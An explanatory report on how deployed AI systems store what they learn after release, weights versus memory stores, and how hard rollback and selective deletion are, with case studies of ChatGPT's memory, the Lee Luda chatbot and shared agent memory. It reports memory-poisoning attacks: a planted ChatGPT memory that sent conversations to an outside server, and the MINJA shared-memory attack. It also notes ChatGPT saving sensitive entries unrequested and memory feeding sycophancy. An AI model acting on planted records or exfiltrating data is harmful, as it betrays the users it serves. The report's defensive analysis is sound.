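# Reversibility, rollback and blast radius of what AI systems learn after deployment

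## Where a deployed AI system stores what it learns, and what undoing it means

Post-deployment learning is any lasting change in an AI system's behaviour that comes from its use after release. A chatbot that greets a returning user by name has learned in this sense, and so has a coding model whose maker retrained it overnight on the suggestions that programmers kept. Some of what a system learns this way will be wrong or private, and some people will deliberately teach it false things, which researchers call poisoning. Somebody then has to remove what the system learned, and how hard that is depends mostly on where the system stored it and what else is stored there.

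### Weights, context and memory

Most current assistants run on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that each set how strongly one unit in a network affects another. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights start out random and training adjusts them gradually until the network does something useful. Each adjustment moves the weights a little in the direction that would reduce the model's error on the current example. What the model learns is spread across the weights, so no single weight stores a fact such as the capital of France.

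A checkpoint is a saved copy of all of a model's weights at one moment, so restoring an earlier version mostly means loading an older file. An adapter is a small set of weights added to a model. Developers train it while the base model stays fixed, and they can attach and detach it.

The context window is the text a model can take in at once, including the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any files the user has pasted in. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A few examples in the window can be enough to teach a model a new notation or a house style of code, according to the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, but this learning does not change the weights and is lost when the conversation ends.

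Developers get around this with a memory store, a set of records kept outside the weights and added to the model's input when relevant. To pick the records, a step called retrieval, software typically compares the user's question with the stored passages and takes the closest matches. It then pastes them into the context window, where the model processes them like any other text. Some products skip the search and instead condense past conversations into a short profile of the user, which they add at the start of every new conversation. Neither method changes the weights. Transformer points out that when Claude seems to remember a user, it is drawing on chat information in a separate database.

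### Two routes to a lasting change

A deployed system can therefore go on learning by writing records that it reads later, or by changing its weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the system at time t as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: the standing instructions, memory, tools and control logic. One kind of update changes only θ, and the other changes only Σ, for example by adding a record to a memory store. A third symbol, X, stands for the temporary state of the current task, such as the conversation so far. X can greatly change what the system does next, but the system discards it when the task ends, so it doesn't count as learning here.

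For the question of undoing what an AI system learns, learning should include the records it writes as well as changes to its weights. Some definitions are narrower. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines continual learning as weights that update from deployment. That usage is reasonable if the question is how to build a more capable model, but records can also change how well a system performs. *Learning on the Job* (2026) left the weights unchanged and paired an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) with an outside memory that collected verdicts and corrections from its past attempts. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a baseline that retrieved from a fixed collection of documents. It also solved 22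 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. Bad notes can presumably also make a system a good deal worse, so its operator will want to know how to undo them.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to Σ as typically faster and more easily reversible, and changes to θ as slow, resource-intensive and global in their effects. This seems right as a rule of thumb, but it doesn't separate what the lesson consists of from who receives it, and the two can vary independently in practice.

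### Medium and scope

The medium of a learned change is text or weights, and its scope is the set of people whose sessions it affects, from one user to all of them. The medium doesn't determine the scope. The best-known products keep text memories private and apply weight changes to everyone, but a system can also share text memories between users or limit a weight change to some of them.

*Eliminate Agent Accuracy Loss with Long-Term Cortex Memory*, from the data platform company Snowflake, demonstrates how learned text can reach many users. The example advertises Snowflake's own product and uses made-up retail data, so it is better evidence of how the mechanism works than of how well it works. A user asks a sales agent how many orders the company had in 2025. The agent answers 11,450 because it counts test orders; the correct figure is 10,891. The user clicks thumbs-down and comments that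 the count looks too high. A language model reads the complaint and the log of what the agent did, then drafts a case file, including a question about whether the count should leave out certain channels. An employee who knows the data answers the question and approves a rule to exclude internal test orders from all metrics. The rule becomes a row in a table. When a different user later asks about orders from January through June 2026, the software retrieves the rule and the agent correctly answers 5,451. Without the memory, it answers 5,734.

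The second user never saw the complaint. If the reviewer had approved a mistaken rule, the mistake would have reached everyone who asked about orders in the same way. A memory store is shared if the system reads its records when serving more than one user, and a change to it can be as far-reaching for those users as retraining.

A provider can also give each user their own weights, through a separate adapter or a separate copy of the model, but this is unusual. Servers are efficient because they process many people's requests together through the same weights. According to the continual-learning essay, giving each user different weights loses this efficiency, so the first uses will probably be updates that a provider computes offline and shares across many users, with custom weights for companies that can pay for them. Sharing learned weights is the cheapest way to serve them, so for now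 cost favors weight changes that affect everyone, though that could change.

The blast radius of a learned change is the set of users and behaviours that it can affect. Snowflake's rule about test orders can reach every user of that agent, but it can affect an answer only when the agent retrieves it as relevant to the question. A change to a model's main weights affects the computation of every answer to every user. Most answers may come out the same, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will change.

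### Three questions to ask of any learned change

If a system stores what it learns as text, a person can read it. In November 2026 Google began rolling out Memory summary, which lets users see, edit and delete what its Gemini assistant retains about them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). Users can also check when an item was added or changed (WAM, 2026, *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary*). That date is part of the item's provenance, the record of which source and which user a learned change came from. Snowflake's demonstration keeps more provenance, because each piece of feedback has an identifier that links it to the question, the database query and the result.

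With weights, an engineer can subtract the old file from the new one and get a long list of differences. The list shows how much the weights changed, but very little about what the change does. The size of the difference can also mislead an auditor, because a small edit can have a large effect. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a case from earlier in November in which researchers at MIT had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, edit 0.016% of the weights of a much smaller model. The smaller model's score on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

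Undoing what a system has learned can mean either rollback or selective removal. Rollback returns the whole system to an earlier saved state, so it also discards everything learned since. Selective removal undoes one learned change and keeps the others. The standard for selective removal is demanding, because the system should end up as it would have been if it had received every lesson except that one. When the lesson is stored in trained weights, researchers call the attempt to remove it unlearning.

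*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry information from one session to the next, observes that an operator can delete a row from a store but has no equivalent operation for a fact in a weight matrix. According to the survey, operators lack a way to trace a behaviour to the update that produced it and to revert that update without replaying the whole training history.

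Deleting stored text doesn't always remove everything derived from it either. Ding and colleagues point out that deletion in current memory systems usually edits only one copy. If the software summarised a conversation on Monday and the user deletes the conversation on Tuesday, the summary can survive, along with cached prompts and the numerical indexes used for retrieval. A delete button can remove only the derived data that the system has tracked.

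Some consequences lie outside the system. If an agent made a payment because of a false memory, restoring last week's memory does not bring the money back. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works for the operations each one dealt with, and counted 269 that touched retrieval and 27 that offered any rollback mechanism. The 27 combine reverting a stored fact, backing out of a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment, and they consider the last rarer still. The counts suggest that researchers have worked far more on retrieving memories than on rolling them back, but they cover research papers rather than products, so companies may have built more rollback mechanisms.

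*Can anyone confine it?* Confining a change means limiting its blast radius before anyone knows whether the change is good. An operator can restrict a record to one account, require human review before a correction enters a shared store, or cap how much any one person can change the weights. Differential privacy is a cap of this last kind, and it sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training. Confinement deserves as much attention as reversal because reversal starts only once somebody notices a problem, and until then the change affects whoever it can reach. Confinement can also fail without anyone noticing. Ding and colleagues warn about summarising steps that merge records from different users or tasks, because the merged record then applies more widely than its sources did, without anyone having decided that it should.

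### Entanglement, worked through with one weight

The difficulty of selective removal from weights is easiest to see in a model small enough to do by hand. Take a model with a single weight, w, that predicts w × x for any input x. It starts at w = 0. After each example it takes one training step of size 0.5 on half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², where y is the answer that the user supplied. The slope of that error with respect to w is (wx − y)x, so the rule for each step is:

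new w = w − 0.5 × (wx − y) × x

User A supplies x = 1, y = 2. The slope is (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, the step is +1, and w becomes 1. User B then supplies x = 1, y = 0. The slope is (1 − 0) × 1 = 1, the step is −0.5, and w becomes 0.5.

Suppose A now asks the operator to remove the lesson, or turns out to have lied. The operator's log lists A's step as +1, and subtracting it gives w = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. But training on B alone would have left w at 0, since a model at w = 0 already predicts B's answer. The subtraction overshoots even though the log is accurate.

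This went wrong because B's step depended on where A had left the weight. B's −0.5 corrected A's lesson, and with that lesson gone there is nothing for it to correct. Only half of A's original push remains in w at the end, so the right amount to subtract was 0.5. We can work that out in this toy example because every later step with x = 1 halves whatever was there before. In a large network, each step depends on all the weights together, and no rule that simple exists.

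Rollback can also give the wrong result, because restoring the checkpoint from before A discards both A's and B's steps. It returns w to 0, which is correct here only because the untrained model already fit B's example. If B's example had y = 1 instead, A's step would move w to 1, B's example would then fit perfectly, and the log would record B's step as zero. Training on B alone would have moved w from 0 to 0.5, but restoring the old checkpoint and subtracting A's step both give 0. Both methods lose B's contribution, and nothing in the log shows that there was one.

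One method that does work is to restore the checkpoint saved before the model learned from A, then retrain on everyone else's data. This takes little effort with two users, but if the model has since learned from a million people, the operator has to keep all their data and pay to train on it again.

If the system stores the same two lessons in a table with one row per user, A's row holds 2 and B's row holds 0. Deleting A's row doesn't change B's.

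The first situation, in which many learned changes share the same weights and none can be removed alone, is called entanglement. The sharing causes the problem, and it can happen in text as well as in weights. If the toy model had two weights, and A's examples changed only the first and B's only the second, subtracting A's recorded step would work perfectly. But if the table also had a line reading "users report values of about 1", an average of A and B, deleting A's row would leave a trace of A in that line.

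Real language models do appear to share weights between lessons in this way. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) trained a model on new facts in a sequence of separate weight updates, and after five later updates the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first task. Rehearsing earlier material alongside each new task raised that to 84.8%. The figures measure forgetting rather than deletion, but it's hard to see how later lessons could erase four fifths of an earlier one without overwriting weights it depended on. Rehearsal also makes a lesson harder to remove, because it trains the old material in again with each new task, so the first task's facts no longer trace back to a single update that an operator could try to reverse.

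### The position in late 2026

Most assistants combine fixed weights with a separate memory store. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both have memory features of this kind, and Gemini's new summary page is a control panel for another. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) see a broader shift, with developers moving work they once expected the weights to do into persistent external structures that people can inspect. They argue that many of the largest gains in reliability have come from changing what surrounds the model. Fixed weights also protect the model. Transformer notes that if a model updated on every piece of user feedback, bad actors could easily teach it racism, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training over time.

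The case for updating the weights instead is that this arrangement is wasteful. Patel estimates that AI laboratories use 30–50% of their computing to serve users, and complains that almost none of it improves the model, even though deployment is where the model's real mistakes appear. He doubts that a growing context can replace putting the lessons from those mistakes back into the weights.

A few companies already put what their models learn in deployment back into the weights. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shipped new weights for its Composer model every few hours based on user behaviour. The startup Trajectory sells retraining as a service. Clients choose an open model and connect their own applications to Trajectory's platform, which automatically retrains the model on feedback about its work. Inc. Russia lists the legal-software firm Harvey and the chipmaker Nvidia among Trajectory's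 customers, and reports that the founders consider their approach safe because humans control the training. With this kind of service, the natural boundary for what a model learns is the client company, which is narrower than the whole public but much wider than one person.

On 27 October, Google Research published a "sleep" method, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it has recently learned into its long-term weights. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, new facts get their own new weights instead of overwriting old ones, which might make them easier to remove. But in a second stage, the model generates practice material that deliberately mixes different areas of knowledge and is then trained on it, which would plausibly make the facts hard to separate again. There is no report of the method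 being used in a product.

In a preprint dated 16 November, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other US universities had an open model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own weights, without training. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The Rio Times found no independent replication as of 26 November. Every session started from the original weights, so bad edits were easy to discard, but no improvement built on an earlier one.

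## ChatGPT's memory: a store kept for one user

ChatGPT stores what it learns about a person as text, in a memory tied to that person's account, so a mistake there shouldn't affect anyone else. It should also be easy to undo, and in the version OpenAI launched in 2024 it nearly was. OpenAI has since made the memory more useful, mostly by having software write and revise it in the background, but this has made it harder for users to know everything the memory holds or to be sure that something is gone.

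### From a list of notes to a background process

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short statements about the user, called saved memories. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how the feature developed, says ChatGPT wrote these only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

The data that users can request from OpenAI show how ChatGPT saves memories. The model calls a tool named "bio", which stores, updates and deletes memory entries. The model passes it a sentence about the user, and the tool returns a message confirming that the "model set context" has changed. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used that message to find memory entries in users' data.

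In April 2025 OpenAI added information drawn from past chats to ChatGPT's memory. A background process, which the company calls dreaming, reviews many conversations and records what seems useful, so the user no longer has to ask ChatGPT to remember it. Saved memories and the information from past chats had separate settings. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* advises people to use saved memories for anything they always want ChatGPT to keep in mind, because ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats.

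On 15 January 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, paying subscribers got a better search of their past chats, with links to any chat that ChatGPT used in an answer. On 4 June, in a larger redesign, OpenAI made the background process the basis of the whole system. The process now maintains a summary of the user and revises it over time. For example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. Where the option is available, users can return to the old list, which OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories.

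According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant personal information when this is likely to improve a response, rather than searching the user's history every time. The information can come from saved memories, past chats, uploaded files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing directions that the user writes. The page doesn't explain how ChatGPT selects what goes into the model's input.

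The blast radius of a wrong entry in ChatGPT's memory is one account, but within that account it can affect more than the wording of answers. ChatGPT may put a user's remembered location or diet into a web search. In the advertising test that OpenAI began in the US in February 2026, memories could also influence which ads a person saw if they had ad personalisation on.

### What a user can check

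Dash and colleagues studied who decides what goes into ChatGPT's memory. They recruited regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the US and Europe, who requested their records under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them. The records of 80 people contained 2,050 memory entries, which belonged to 65 of them. In conversations that produced at least one entry, about one in eleven user messages led to an entry.

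The researchers then searched the message behind each entry for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget". They found such a request for only 84 entries, or 4%, and counted the other 96% as initiated by ChatGPT. The search probably missed some requests, because the trigger words listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mostly in other languages. But even with three times as many requests, nearly nine in ten entries would be unrequested. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy in ChatGPT, similarly found that 4.64% of 7,051 memory updates followed a direct command.

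*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* presents this result as a challenge to OpenAI's assurance that users control what ChatGPT remembers. That is slightly overstated, because when Dash and colleagues consulted OpenAI's memory FAQ in January 2026, it also disclosed that ChatGPT might save useful details without a request. Still, a user who read only the assurance about control could easily have expected otherwise.

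Dash and colleagues found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of the entries ChatGPT saved. They also found data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, in 7% of entries, affecting 54% of participants. OpenAI says that it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 entries, so the 28% could be off by a fair amount.

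The paper also reports psychological information in 52% of entries. The model's labels matched the human ones much better here, at 93%, but the category is very broad, covering any reference to a person's mental state. Within it, 73% of entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal. Many of these are presumably ordinary notes about what someone likes. Other entries are more intimate, such as one recording that a user had been lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user feared failure in major career decisions.

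Most entries were faithful to what people had said. GPT-4o compared them with the users' histories and rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the entries rated unsupported were probably based on files the user had uploaded, which GPT-4o couldn't see. The paper's headline figure of 84% "directly grounded" comes from a weaker test, the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's messages or earlier memories. Accurate entries can also cause problems. Dash and colleagues worry that constant adaptation to a user's beliefs will create a filter bubble, and memory may contribute to sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree.

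Inferred entries are harder to check than entries that record what a user said. One participant asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana, though the request may have been for a friend's party. If a user says "I'm vegetarian" and ChatGPT saves it, she can compare the entry with her own words. To check an inferred entry, she has to recall the request, work out what ChatGPT inferred from it and judge whether the inference is right. She also has to think of looking, since she never asked for the entry. An entry about her fears is harder still to check, because she may not be sure herself whether it is true.

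Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones. The overlap between an entry's words and the user's messages in the same conversation was 63%. It rose to 70% when the researchers included memories from that conversation, and to 84% when they included the user's wider history. This is weak evidence, because any longer text will contain more of an entry's words. If Dash and colleagues are right, though, a user who deletes one mistaken entry could leave behind several others that depended on it.

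These entries come from the older system, which kept saved memories in a list that a user could read in full. The summary introduced in June gives only a high-level view. OpenAI acknowledges that it may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary, and some that come from sources the interface doesn't display individually. A user can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but the answer is also generated text and could have gaps too. Because the background process keeps revising the memory, any check may be out of date within days.

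It is now easier to find out where a strange answer came from, but harder to get a complete list of what might influence the next one. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that memories in the original design weren't linked to specific conversations. Since May 2026, some responses have had a Sources button that lets the user open the chat, saved memory, file or email that ChatGPT drew on. OpenAI cautions that Sources may not show every factor.

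### Deleting one fact

A user might mention her epilepsy in a chat about travel insurance. ChatGPT could save it as a memory, the background process could add it to her summary, and a month later ChatGPT could bring it up in a chat about renting a car. The fact would then be in two chats, a saved memory and a summary, and might also be in OpenAI's logs. Each control affects only some of these copies, according to the memory help page and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

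| What the user does | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the saved memory | The entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log of the deleted entry for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the original chat | The chat, from her view at once and from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with some exceptions | The saved memory and any other chat that mentions the fact |
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Nothing, though ChatGPT should refer to the fact less | Every copy |
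| Turns off "Reference chat history" | Information that ChatGPT derived from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Disconnects an app such as Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to the app | Past chats that used the app's contents |

To remove the fact completely, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first shared it. OpenAI also tells users to check the summary, other chats (including archived ones), files and connected apps for the information, a search they have to do themselves. The help page doesn't mention backups, but the 30-day promise for deleted chats refers to OpenAI's systems in general, which presumably include backups.

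If a user deletes a memory but keeps the chat it came from, the fact can come back. OpenAI warns in "Delete and turn off memory" that if the user later turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the remaining chats. The chat is like a model's training data, in that the software can derive the deleted fact from it again.

Neither the user nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, even if it was deleted by mistake. On some plans, the saved-memory controls include a version history, which is the closest thing to rollback that the help page mentions, but it doesn't cover chats.

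If a personal account has the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, OpenAI may use its chats and remembered information to improve its models. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. If the epilepsy chat went into training before its author deleted it, none of these controls would take it out of the weights. The 30-day promise also excludes chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account. De-identification, if it works, should at least stop anyone from connecting the epilepsy chat to its author.

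### When a court stopped the deletions

The 30-day promise has another exception, for legal obligations, which applied on a very large scale in 2025. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing OpenAI over copyright. At their request, a federal court in New York ordered the company on 13 May to "preserve and segregate all output log data", including logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on 3 June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), calling the order unprecedented and arguing that it disregarded the privacy decisions of hundreds of millions of users. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the order covered even private chats, so users couldn't avoid it by choosing a mode that normally leaves no history.

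On 9 October, Judge Ona Wang ended OpenAI's ongoing preservation obligations by filing an order that both sides had negotiated, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to keep chats marked for deletion from 26 September onward. It would continue to preserve what it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Willison (2025) notes in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* that the company also had to keep data from certain flagged accounts. Two weeks later, the Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep a specific set of user data from April to September 2025, according to OpenAI's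 *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

An American who deleted a chat in July 2025 would have seen it disappear, but OpenAI kept a copy, which the October agreement didn't require it to destroy. The order probably didn't change how ChatGPT behaved, since OpenAI had to store the logs separately and presumably didn't use them for personalisation. Deletion still worked for a user who wanted ChatGPT to stop bringing up her epilepsy, but not for one who wanted nobody to have a record of it, and that failure had nothing to do with the memory's design.

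### Keeping information out

Deletion takes a lot of work, so it may be easier to stop ChatGPT from saving a fact at all. Temporary chats don't create or update memories. OpenAI doesn't use them for training while they remain temporary, though it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat FAQ*. A user can also limit a project to its own memory. ChatGPT then draws only on chats within the project and keeps information from the project out of memory used elsewhere.

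Dash and colleagues tried a different approach, called Attribution Shield, in which a separate model rewrites a question so that it no longer describes the person asking. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. They tested this on about 36 questions that had led to memories. GPT-4o judged at least 94% of the rewritten questions to be less revealing than the originals, and the answers stayed useful in around nine cases in ten. This is promising, but it relies on a model's judgment of which wording was more private. The researchers didn't report whether ChatGPT stopped saving memories when given the rewritten questions, and the Nirvana example suggests that it can infer something personal from a fairly impersonal request.

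### False memories that somebody else planted

Memory stays within an account. When OpenAI let people switch between two accounts on their phones in October 2026, each account kept its own memory, and sharing a chat by link doesn't share the memory sources behind it. This separation matters most when an attacker plants the false information. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an outsider could get ChatGPT to save false statements about a user, which carried over into later conversations. In one demonstration, a planted memory caused ChatGPT to keep sending the user's new conversations to a server Rehberger controlled. Security firms reported more cases of planted memories in 2026, though as of November researchers still seemed to be behind most known attacks.

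A planted memory can influence ChatGPT's answers in the same way as a real one. It can skew a recommendation weeks later in an unrelated conversation, so the user may never trace the recommendation back to the conversation in which ChatGPT saved the memory. But it affects only that user. To mislead a thousand people, an attacker has to get the memory into a thousand accounts, whereas one false record might be enough in a store that many users read.

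With the old list, clean-up is fairly simple because the user can find the false entry and delete it. In the newer system, the false statement may be in the summary, or ChatGPT may still be able to use it even if the summary omits it. The Sources button can help her find the chat, file or email it came from. She needs to remove that as well, or the background process may pick up the same statement again. If she can't find the source, she can delete the remembered information, turn memory off, and clear any suspicious chats and files before turning memory back on.

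An unpersonalised temporary chat offers a rough test of whether memory caused an odd recommendation, because ChatGPT uses no memories, custom instructions or plugins there. If the recommendation disappears in that chat and returns in a regular one, one of those three is a likely cause. Answers vary between attempts anyway, so the user would want to repeat the test.

Cleaning the memory doesn't recover data that has already left the account. For people worried about data theft, OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode, which became available to all logged-in users in June 2026. It limits what ChatGPT can do by restricting live web browsing and other network features that an attacker could use to extract data. Its stated purpose is to prevent data leaks, so a user who turns it on should still check ChatGPT's memory for false entries.

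## Lee Luda and shared agent memory: stores that serve many users

A false memory in ChatGPT affects one person because the software reads each account's records only when it serves that account. Without that rule, any text in the store could reach any user. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot launched in 2020, drew its replies from about 100 million private messages and could send any of them to anyone who talked to it. Developers now also give AI agents memories that are shared among users. These can have much better access rules, but a note that is right for the person who prompted it can still be wrong for another user.

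### A database of other people's messages

The start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. About 820,000 people talked to it before the company suspended it on 12 January 2021, according to *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, an interview with the company's chief executive by Kim Jung-min and Chea (2021).

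Luda's sentences came from users of two other Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. People gave Science of Love their conversations on KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app, and it estimated how much affection the two sides felt. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied* explains what South Korea's privacy regulator found when it investigated. Scatter Lab had used the messages in two ways:

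- It trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses.
- It put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database of replies, and Luda answered by picking one of them.

The trained model selected a sentence that suited the conversation, and a real woman had once written that sentence to somebody else. The app users had agreed, by logging in, to terms that mentioned "New Service Development". The regulator decided that this didn't count as consent, because nobody could have foreseen a chatbot like Luda from that phrase.

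Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that Luda gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab disputes this. It told Kim Jung-min and Chea that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or pixelated, and that it had stripped letters and numbers from the database beforehand. This cleaning would remove bank account numbers, but presumably not first names written in Korean. The regulator found 22 first names and 34 place names among 1,431 messages that Scatter Lab had published with its models on the code-sharing site GitHub. At least some identifying details therefore survived the company's cleaning, though it isn't clear how many strangers saw any through Luda.

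Luda wasn't learning from its own users, so this is not quite post-deployment learning. But its reply database worked like a shared memory store, and the case shows what happens when such a store has no rule about who may receive what. It also shows that readable text can be impractical to inspect in full. Anyone at Scatter Lab could have read a given message, but reading all 100 million at one per second would take more than three years without a break.

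### What Scatter Lab could delete

Removing a message from a reply database is easy, and the chatbot can't send it afterwards, but the company first has to know which messages belong to the person asking for removal. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that Scatter Lab described the database as separate sentences with no identifying information. If the company had also cut the link between each sentence and its sender, it couldn't have found one woman's messages. De-identification gives senders some privacy, but it can also destroy the record of who sent each message, which selective removal depends on.

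On 15 January 2021, Scatter Lab announced that it would destroy both the reply database and the trained conversation model once the investigations ended. It would keep the original chats in the two apps unless a user asked for deletion. By August the company said it had erased all the databases and conversations collected for developing Luda, but it did not mention the trained model. It also could not erase any copies that outsiders had downloaded from GitHub, where the files had been public for about fifteen months.

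The regulator imposed a penalty of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations, or roughly 172 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 users. Users also sued, and in June 2025 a Seoul court rejected the company's argument that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. The court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per affected user, and Scatter Lab appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

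Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that generates its own sentences instead of retrieving stored ones, according to *SK Telecom invests in chatbot start-up Scatter Lab*. The Asia Business Daily's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports that Scatter Lab discarded the old training data. The company also asked Science of Love users for consent again. While the new version was in development, the chief executive said that Luda would use its data only as a hint, so that after learning from "I'm still doing this", for instance, it might say "I'm working hard".

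This makes a stranger much less likely to receive somebody's exact words, but it also makes deletion harder, because whatever the new Luda learned from a message is now in its weights. The redesign gave up some reversibility for better confinement, which was probably the right choice for a product whose users had never agreed to have their messages shared.

### When one user's habit becomes everyone's rule

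Teams share an agent's memory so that the agent can reuse a solution when a colleague asks something similar. But the solution may contain a choice that suited only the person who first asked. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often such a choice spoils another user's answer when nobody intends harm.

The researchers used two kinds of shared store. One belonged to EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about hospital records. It saves each question with its background knowledge and the code that answered it, and retrieves similar cases later. The researchers ran it on two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU. The other was the full conversation history of an agent in a simulated Slack workspace. The agent had access to all of it, whichever user was asking. Both agents ran on GPT-4o.

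The researchers wrote 34 "source" conversations, each with a choice that was reasonable in that conversation. In one, a user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and told the agent to count microbiology cultures as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. A second user asked for the five most frequent lab tests without mentioning cultures, and the agent still included them. In a Slack example, the agent told a user that the #general channel was only for official announcements, and the user agreed. When someone else later asked it to post a survey in the channel with the most members, it chose #random, which halved the survey's reach.

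To measure the effect, they had the agent do the same later task with what it retrieved from the store as it was before the source conversation, and again with what it retrieved from the store afterward. They counted the later user's task as contaminated if the record added by that conversation changed the output. They used only tasks that the agent got right with the earlier store, paired each source conversation with up to three of them, and ran every pair three times. They then repeated the test with a cleaning step, in which a language model rewrote each record before it entered the store to try to remove the local choices.

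| Shared store | Contaminated runs | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Slack conversation history | 57% | 6% |
| eICU questions and code | 71% | 33% |
| MIMIC-III questions and code | 60% | 41% |

Cleaning worked well for conversations but much less well for records containing code. The rewriting step removed sentences such as "round costs to the nearest integer" but left the rounding function in the saved code, and the agent kept copying it. An engineer could in principle find and delete a rounding function, but a choice such as counting each patient once can shape the whole program. Cleaning barely helped with such choices on MIMIC-III, where contamination fell from 44% to 41%.

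Yang and colleagues designed the sources to cause errors and chose later tasks that resembled them, so these percentages are closer to the chance that a misleading record does damage once a related question comes up. They don't estimate how often shared memory goes wrong in ordinary use. The test was also fairly small, with nine sources for Slack, and it used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. A newer model might be less likely to apply a rule meant for someone else's dashboard.

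The kind of failure is more worrying than the rate. On eICU, almost all the contaminated runs that failed produced a confident wrong answer. On MIMIC-III, where the queries were more complicated, 41% of failures produced no answer, which a user would at least notice. A doctor who receives a plausible but wrong list of lab tests has no reason to suspect that a colleague's dashboard affected it.

### Poisoned shared memory

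An attacker can deliberately use shared memory to affect other users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user who can only send the agent queries. The agent saves misleading records from those exchanges and later uses them when it answers other people. The paper reports a high success rate across several agents and recommends isolating users' memories and requiring strong user authentication.

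Unlike a memory planted in one ChatGPT account, a poisoned record in a shared store can mislead everyone whose questions are similar enough for the agent to retrieve it. Ding and colleagues add that corrupt records can spread between agents faster than safety checks on each agent can contain them, because every agent treats the store as reliable. If one agent reads a bad record and saves a conclusion based on it, a second agent treats that conclusion as another agent's finding.

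For the operator, MINJA and the accidental cases are much alike. Yang and colleagues took their shared hospital-records setting from the MINJA work. Nothing in the note about microbiology cultures would trigger a filter for malicious instructions, and the cleanup is the same whether a note's author meant to deceive or was only describing a dashboard.

### Tracing what a bad record left behind

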